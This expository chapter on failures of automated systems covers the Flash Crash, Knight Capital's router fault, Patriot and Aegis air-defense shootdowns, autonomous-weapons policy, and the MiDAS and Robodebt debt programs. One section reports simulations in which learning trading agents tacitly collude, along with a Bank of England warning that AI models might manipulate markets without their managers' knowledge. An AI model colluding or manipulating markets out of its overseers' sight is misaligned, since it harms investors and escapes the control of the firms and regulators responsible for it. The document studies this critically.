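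High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The CFTC and SEC staff found that the selling algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

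At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for this contract. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction. The price steadied and soon began to recover.

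The pause covered only one market. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, testified that the Dow kept falling until 2:47, when it was 9.16 percent below the previous day's close. Buyers also became scarce for some individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Many of the orders came from small investors. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

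Exchanges later canceled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Few kinds of machine failure allow anyone to undo the harm in this way. But the exchanges canceled only trades at least 60 percent away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at half price still bore the loss.

### Disagreement over the cause

Slides for *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures market, cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80 percent of American retail advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. Some people also suspected a typing error or a cyberattack at first, but Compliance Week reported that the regulators' preliminary inquiry found no evidence of either.

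In their published paper *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records from over 15,000 trading accounts. From the three days before the crash, they identified accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any time. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They then tested whether the relationship between each group's holdings and price movements changed on 6 May. It changed for the Market Makers, but hardly did for the High Frequency Traders while prices were falling.

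This is evidence against the view that high-frequency programs in the futures market panicked, but they may still have done harm. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold. A program that follows its usual policy can do more damage than usual when there are fewer buyers. In a 2011 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling.

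The exchange disputed the role of the large sale. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale. But volume is a poor measure here, because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. It is more useful to compare the sale with the number of contracts the intermediaries were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the High Frequency Traders and Market Makers together never held more than 6,000.

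The large sale is a plausible trigger but cannot be the whole explanation. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in the next several minutes, while the price was rising. The effect of its selling depended on how many others were willing to buy, and some researchers look for the cause in those conditions. Menkveld and Yueshen, for example, argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. In 2015 American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he intended to cancel.

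### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 has a much clearer cause. Knight was a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in American shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to one of Knight's order routers, a program that divided customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges.

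Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that day. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and meant the new code to replace it. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check.

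Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the completed shares to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. On the eighth server the old code now ran in an open loop, sending orders no matter how many shares it had traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

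From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and lagged when volume was high.

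Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been working correctly, but removing the code activated Power Peg on them as well.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It had fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

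| | October 1987 | Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | The fall was obvious at once, the reasons for it were not | Minutes; investigators took months to publish an explanation | Staff saw the positions at the opening, after 97 unheeded e-mails |
| Time to stop | No automatic market-wide halt existed | Five-second pause 13 minutes after the large sale began; shares fell a little longer | About 45 minutes |
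| Harm | 22.6 percent fall in one day | Losses for some investors; nearly 21,000 trades canceled | Over $460 million for Knight; distorted prices for others |
| Other copies | Market-wide halts from 1988 | Halts, then price bands, for single stocks | Attempted repair spread the fault to seven servers |

Financial losses are easier to confine than the damage from plane crashes or explosions, since exchanges can cancel trades and a firm's own capital can absorb its losses. But trading programs are useful because they are fast, and that speed makes it more important to stop them quickly when they fail. A 45-minute delay would be short for an airline inspecting its probes, but it was long enough for Knight to lose heavily.

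### Halts, price bands and limits on orders

Each crash led regulators to add or change safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reported that the Brady task force had called for "circuit-breaker mechanisms" such as price limits and coordinated trading halts. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts that year. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, so the Flash Crash did not trigger a halt. Since 2013 a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 has stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, with further thresholds at 13 and 20 percent.

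Regulators also added protection for individual stocks. Weeks after the Flash Crash, the exchanges began a trial in which any S&P 500 stock that rose or fell 10 percent within five minutes stopped trading for the next five. Price bands later replaced these halts. The bands block trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5 percent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses.

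Pre-trade limits check orders before they reach the market, whereas halts and bands react to prices afterward. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to have controls that block orders that are erroneous, duplicate earlier orders or would take the firm beyond a preset amount of capital. The rule was in force when Knight's router failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the review had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A limit that automatically blocked orders beyond the firm's capital threshold would have stopped the losses even if no one had understood Power Peg.

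It is harder to tell whether a halt calms selling. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC come back to the flash crash* reported CME's view that its five-second pause may have moderated the slide by giving the market time to find buyers. The timing supports this, since the price steadied as soon as trading resumed. However, buyers might have returned without the pause because prices were so low, and there is no way to check.

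A halt could also speed up selling if traders rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. Gould (1988) warned in testimony after the 1987 crash that narrow price limits and frequent shutdowns would themselves disrupt markets. China's experience in January 2016 fits this warning. New rules there required a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On the fourth day of trading under these rules, the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system.

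In the United States, the 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index did not reach the 13 percent threshold on any of those days. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries had different investors and different news to absorb. Still, China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who expected a little more selling after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately. The evidence favors widely spaced thresholds and suggests that halts can either calm or worsen a panic.

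### Traders that learn to collude

The programs in these cases followed rules that people had written. A newer kind learns its policy by reinforcement learning. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulated speculators of this kind learn "without agreement, communication, or intent" to earn more than they would under competition.

The simulation puts several speculators in a repeated market game based on a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. Each speculator has private information about an asset's value. If it trades aggressively, its orders move the price and reveal that information to others, which reduces its profit. The speculators would earn more in total if they all traded cautiously, but each could gain in the short run by trading more than the others.

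According to Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a set of slides discussing the paper, the speculators use Q-learning. A Q-learner stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run profit from placing order *a* in situation *s*. After each round it updates the estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

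where π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, α controls how much weight the latest result receives, and ρ controls how much future profit counts. The reward is the speculator's own profit. Nothing in the formula refers to the other speculators.

Dou and colleagues identify two ways collusion can arise. In the first, the speculators learn to respond to prices in a way that punishes whoever trades too much. Suppose two cautious speculators earn 10 each per round. If one trades aggressively, it earns 14 that round, but the other then does the same and both earn 7 for a while. The aggressive speculator gains 4 once and loses 3 in each round of punishment, so two such rounds make the deviation unprofitable if future profit counts almost as much as present profit. Punishment requires a price that reveals the deviation, so it works when random trading by others is low and many investors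 trade without regard to information about the asset's value.

The other mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias, comes from a flaw in learning and needs no punishment. Suppose an aggressive order earns 13 or loses 7 with equal probability, an average gain of 3, while a cautious order always earns 2. A learner with α = 0.5 that ignores future rounds starts with an estimate of 3 for the aggressive order. One loss lowers it to −2. The learner now prefers the cautious order and, once it has stopped experimenting, never discovers its mistake. If the aggressive order had earned 13 instead, the learner would have kept placing such orders, and later losses would have corrected its optimism. Learners therefore abandon strategies they undervalue but keep testing those they overvalue. When all the speculators share this bias, they end up trading cautiously.

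Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues deny that any agreement exists. This complaint about the word is fair, especially for over-pruning, in which no speculator responds to any other, but it does not affect the finding about profits and prices. Knowledge at Wharton quotes the researchers' warning that AI traders can collude without the explicit coordination that violates antitrust law, so the lack of an agreement is part of the problem for regulators.

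The stronger reason for caution is that these results come from simulations. Yang notes that they concern behavior after learning has stabilized in an endlessly repeated game. Real markets change while programs are still learning, and competing firms use different algorithms, which may weaken a bias that depends on all the programs learning the same way. The simulations show that such collusion is possible, but they are not evidence that it is already happening on exchanges.

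In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers' knowledge. It also warned that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

The existing safeguards would be poorly suited to learned collusion. Market halts and price bands react to sudden price movements, and pre-trade limits block orders that are too large or repeated, but speculators that have learned to trade cautiously place smaller orders and move prices less. To detect the collusion, a regulator would have to estimate what profits and prices would have been under competition. Even then, as with learned components in flight control, there might be no rule to rewrite, and a firm that retrained its program on the same reward could get the same behavior again.

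## Automated air-defense engagement

The crew of an air-defense system may have less than a minute to prevent a mistaken missile hit, which cannot be undone the way exchanges could cancel many of the Flash Crash's trades. A system that wrongly holds its fire can do just as much harm, because the attacking missile then gets through.

### From radar echo to launch

An air-defense system's radar sends out pulses and receives their echoes from objects. The computer links successive echoes into a track, which gives an object's position, speed and direction. It classifies the track, for example as a friendly aircraft or a hostile missile, then ranks the threats, assigns a weapon to each target and fires.

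The ranking of threats depends on speed as well as distance. Suppose a battery tracks a missile 60 kilometers away flying at 1.5 kilometers a second, and an aircraft 30 kilometers away flying at 0.25 kilometers a second. The missile would arrive in 40 seconds and the aircraft in two minutes. A system that ranks threats by arrival time would deal with the missile first, although it is twice as far away.

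A Patriot crew approves each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew vetoes the shot. Hawley, who worked on the system for 35 years as an engineering psychologist for the US Army, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

| Step | What Patriot's computer does | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Registers radar echoes | Choose beforehand which kinds of object to engage |
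| Track | Predicts where the object will appear next | Restart the system if tracking gets worse |
| Classify | Compares the track with stored criteria | Question the result, using outside information |
| Rank and assign | Orders the threats and picks a launcher | Take launchers off ready status |
| Fire (semi-automatic) | Waits for authorization | Approve or refuse |
| Fire (automatic) | Launches | Halt the engagement in time |
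| Intercept | Guides the missile to the target | Abort the missile in flight |

The right-hand column overstates the crew's power. The Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 flew at about 3,750 miles an hour, or roughly a mile a second, so a crew that detected one 60 miles away had about a minute to respond. Hawley considers such engagements too fast and too complex for a person to take part in directly. He mainly objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the system.

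The shipboard Aegis system follows a similar sequence, and the parameters its crew sets in advance could include a target's speed, altitude and heading. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun used as a ship's last defense, and in automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires on targets by itself. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the last two kilometers to the ship in less than seven seconds. The crew can hardly judge individual targets in that time, so its most important decision is when to switch the gun to automatic.

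### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Scud hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that protected the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the tracking step.

Once the radar had detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time since the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud.

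Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

$$100 \times 3600 \times 10 = 3{,}600{,}000 \text{ ticks}$$

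$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time. GAO reported that the range gate shifted by 687 meters as a result, about five times the shift at which Patriot could no longer track a Scud.

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel considers the clock's relative error, which is about one part in a million however long the clock has run. If the radar detects a Scud twice, one second apart, and both times are wrong by the same proportion, the interval between them is wrong by only a millionth of a second. The full 0.34-second error can affect the prediction only if the software compares a slow time with a more accurate one. The fault must therefore have involved both rounding and an inconsistency between different parts of the calculation.

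The Army knew about the problem before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Army officials did not work out that the shift would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, at which point Patriot would stop tracking Scuds. They assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

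Restarting a battery took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. If the warning had told crews to restart at least every 20 hours, the battery could probably have tracked the Scud without any new software, though its missiles might still have missed.

### Iran Air 655

Unlike the Dhahran battery, which acted on a wrong calculation, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* had correct data but misread them. On 3 July 1988, the ship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

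The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Fogarty found that the crew misinterpreted Aegis data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing. They concluded that it was flying as fast as a fighter and descending toward the ship, possibly to attack. The captain judged it a threat and ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed it nine miles away. At the speed Fogarty reported, it would have covered that distance in little more than a minute.

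The captain chose to launch, and Aegis did not select the airliner and fire at it from its own measurements, so this case does not belong in the record of automated firing decisions. It also doesn't show that automatic mode would have been safer. An automatic rule that engaged only descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but a broader rule might not have.

The *Vincennes* shootdown is evidence about how well human approval works as a safeguard. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defense systems, also treats it this way, discussing it in a chapter on the operator's role along with two later airliner shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020. People introduced the error on the *Vincennes*, although the continuum argument relies on them to contain errors made by machines.

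The machine may still have contributed to the crash, since correct data are of little use if a frightened crew cannot read them quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays that show critical information about approaching targets and to test operators' psychological readiness for combat.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

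During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March, and both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado met them when it began to descend. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower.

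Aircraft also carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, so that their own side can recognize them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, but no warning appeared in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, though a transponder without power would not have answered either kind of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew also had little information about the surrounding airspace.

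The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the Tornado's classification and its destruction, including the missile's flight. The crew queried the Tornado, got no answer and fired, in line with their rules of engagement. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army trained crews to engage early and to trust the system.

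A person made the final decision to fire on the Tornado but had almost no information independent of the machine's classification, and human approval adds little protection under those conditions.

Afterward, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later in the campaign, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor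 destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

Under the new safeguard, the ordinary order to make a launcher ready now amounted to permission to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board judged him with hindsight and the crews had followed their training.

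The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defense in 2003 a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it defended, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. In the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. The system shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. It made only 11 engagements in total, however, so 18 percent of its targets were friendly aircraft. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare misclassifications can make up a large share of the targets a system selects. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks,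 not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and repairing the identification equipment, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

Hawley traces the mismatch to the origin of the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. After the mode appeared to succeed against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on it, while cutting training and assigning less experienced crews.

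Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, and he recalls that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. This is his own account of an ignored warning, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. His crews faced the difficulty Bainbridge described, having to take over suddenly after hours of monitoring.

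He does not want the Army to abolish the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that checks every target may be too slow to stop them. More human control would make friendly aircraft safer, but it could leave people on the ground less protected.

### Why stopping the system can be dangerous

| | Dhahran | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Israeli data revealed the fault two weeks earlier | After the shootdown | After the shootdown | After the launch |
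| Time to stop | A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, but the crew did not know it needed one | Little more than a minute at most | About a minute before firing | Only the missile's flight time |
| Harm | 28 deaths | 290 deaths | 2 deaths | 1 death |
| Other copies | Corrected software reached Dhahran a day late | Planned changes to displays and operator testing | Launchers on standby, which contributed to the next shootdown | The Air Force restricted firing |

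The death tolls are no larger than those of the worst airliner crashes, but a mistaken engagement is harder to recover from. When the computers on Qantas flight 72 pitched the nose down, the crew was able to return the aircraft to its altitude. After a mistaken launch, a Patriot crew can only abort the missile, and it must discover the mistake before the missile reaches its target.

Switching off most of the earlier systems limits the damage. A house without a furnace gets cold slowly, and a broker that disconnects its order router stops losing money. An air-defense battery under attack has no equally safe state, as the Dhahran battery's failure to fire showed.

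After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. This prevented further mistakes, and Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. But he points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the order in effect made Patriot unusable. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but if it had, the order meant to prevent friendly fire might have allowed another missile strike like the one at Dhahran.

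### What secrecy leaves out

The public can read only a short summary of the Defense Science Board's report because the full version is classified. Even people with access to secret files often lack the data they need. The board wrote that it often could not determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. In 1991 Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and they gave the warning about the clock.

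Official claims can also be wrong. After the 1991 war, Patriot's project manager said the system had succeeded against 70 percent of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it. Officials first said that Iran Air 655 was diving outside its normal corridor. The Fogarty investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

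Near misses are even harder to count. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode almost caused friendly-fire shootdowns in 1991. Airlines, by contrast, had reported sixteen possible probe failures before flight 447. Military near misses probably go unreported more often than shootdowns, because governments can hardly conceal the loss of an allied aircraft, while a launch that a crew halted in time may leave no public trace. The public record therefore probably understates both how often these systems err and how often people correct them.

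### American policy on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapon systems is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not cover mines, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a U.S. government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term.

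The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets after the operator has handed over control. Patriot in automatic mode seems to count as autonomous, because its crew chooses a kind of target in advance rather than a particular object.

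Officials still describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is the misunderstanding Horowitz identified. The directive requires human judgment but not approval of every shot.

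Several decisions in 2026 pointed toward more autonomy. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. When the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon retaliated. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the January memo had apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The Congressional Research Service still listed that requirement in late March, so the memo had apparently not changed the directive itself.

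In April the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The new text covers future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. This would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the reply describes current ones.

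On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied forces. He noted that the existing directive requires procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow people to terminate their use. Realistic testing might have exposed Patriot's overly broad criteria, and limiting the area of operation reduces the harm from faults that testing misses.

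The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to deploy autonomous systems faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plans in September. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the target for the command's initial operations.

New wording in the directive may matter less than what crews learn. Patriot operated for about two decades under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the requirement, so developers and commanders could claim to meet it by putting someone at the console. After 2003 the Army taught operators to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much. Hawley reports that when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the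 kinds of mistakes that had led to the shootdowns.

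## Automated decisions about benefits and debts

An automated program in Michigan that accused unemployed people of fraud and another in Australia that billed people for welfare debts each made thousands of errors. It was physically possible to switch both off. Officials had almost two years to question the Michigan program and more than four years to question the Australian one, while a Patriot crew had about a minute to question its computer's classification of an aircraft.

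### Findings from records

Programs of this kind work from records that people created for other purposes, such as employers' wage reports, rather than from a thermometer or radar. A typical program compares two records about the same person. If they differ, it applies a written rule and issues a finding, for example that the person owes $3,000. The agency's legal power to collect the money, often by keeping part of the person's later benefits or tax refund, takes the place of an actuator.

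A program that issues debt notices gets no feedback on whether its findings are right, because sending a notice does not change the wage report the finding was based on. It runs in an open loop, like a boiler timer, whereas a thermostat measures the effect of the heat it turns on. Someone else has to notice an error, and the first person able to do so is usually the one who receives the notice.

### MiDAS

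The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for unemployment claims in which the claimant's information did not match the employer's. Michigan Public (2015) quoted a claimants' advocate who called the result "robo-fraud", because the system flagged a mismatch and then quickly issued a finding of fraud without human intervention. In 2014 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency found fraud in over 26,000 cases, more than five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much would owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest.

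The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015. It then set out to review about 50,000 cases from the previous 22 months, involving about 40,000 people. The computer alone had decided more than 20,000 of them. According to the Associated Press (2017), the state's review found an error rate of 93 percent in those cases.

Staff had some involvement in the other 28,000 or so. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454 of these findings. Reviewers upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent.

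The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so these figures don't establish that staff halved the error rate. Staff involvement did little to correct one fault. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, would average $500 a week over the quarter and so appear to have hidden earnings while out of work. An employee who checked the finding against the same average would see nothing wrong, much as the crew that shot down the Tornado had little information apart from the computer's classification.

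The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. The agency then reversed findings based on them unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been overpaid, but the agency lacked adequate evidence of this.

By May 2017 the agency had refunded $722,093 in this second part of the review. It owed refunds in only 13 percent of the reversed cases, because it often had not yet collected any of the penalty. Claims for further damages took much longer. In July 2022 the state supreme court allowed a lawsuit begun seven years earlier to continue (Michigan Public, *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek*, 2022). The case was settled in January 2024, with $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty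 Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

Bridge Michigan reports that the state acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. But when an earlier ruling revived the same lawsuit, the Michigan news service Gongwer noted that the state had never really explained whether MiDAS had malfunctioned or had worked as designed with the wrong settings. The averaging suggests that at least part of the problem was a rule people had chosen.

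### Robodebt

Australia used the same kind of averaging on a much larger scale. Its welfare payments depended on what a recipient earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn's (2017) report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, says the comparison turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the roughly 20,000 highest-risk cases and could require employers to supply the missing details.

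For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions. It could plan so many partly because it would no longer ask employers for information, which recipients now had to provide themselves. Staff began applying the new approach, including averaging, by hand in July 2015. The full automated rollout started in September 2016 and allowed the department to apply averaging to far more people. By Christmas, according to the legal magazine LSJ, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

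The program that became known as Robodebt divided a person's recorded income evenly over the fortnights of a job and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person appeared to have been overpaid, the program sent a letter asking them to confirm or update the information. According to the Federal Court judgment by Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, if the person did not reply or sent too little evidence, the program assumed the averaged income was correct, calculated a debt and sent a demand for payment. The government could then take money from the person's tax refund or bank account.

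An invented example shows how the error arises. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300. Someone who earns *y* in a fortnight should receive

$$b(y)=\max\bigl(0,\;500-0.5\max(0,\,y-300)\bigr)$$

A woman earns $2,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights, a total of $6,500. The tax office correctly records her yearly income as $33,800. If the program spreads this over 26 fortnights, she appears to have earned $1,300 in each of them. At that income the benefit is zero, so the program calculates that she must repay the whole $6,500.

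Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose a man earns $600 in every second fortnight, never reports it and receives a $500 benefit every fortnight for a year. He should have received $350 in each of the 13 fortnights he worked, so he owes $1,950. But his average income is $300, just low enough for the full benefit, so the program calculates no debt. Glenn confirms that averaging helped some people and overstated what others owed. When he asked the department how often each happened, it said it had not modeled this.

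The first person in the example might even confirm the figures that produce her false debt, because her yearly total is correct. In one of Glenn's cases, a security guard he calls Mr. S accepted the tax office's figure online and received a bill for $3,777.43. His income had varied with his shifts, and he said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. The department reduced the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment and updated his income details.

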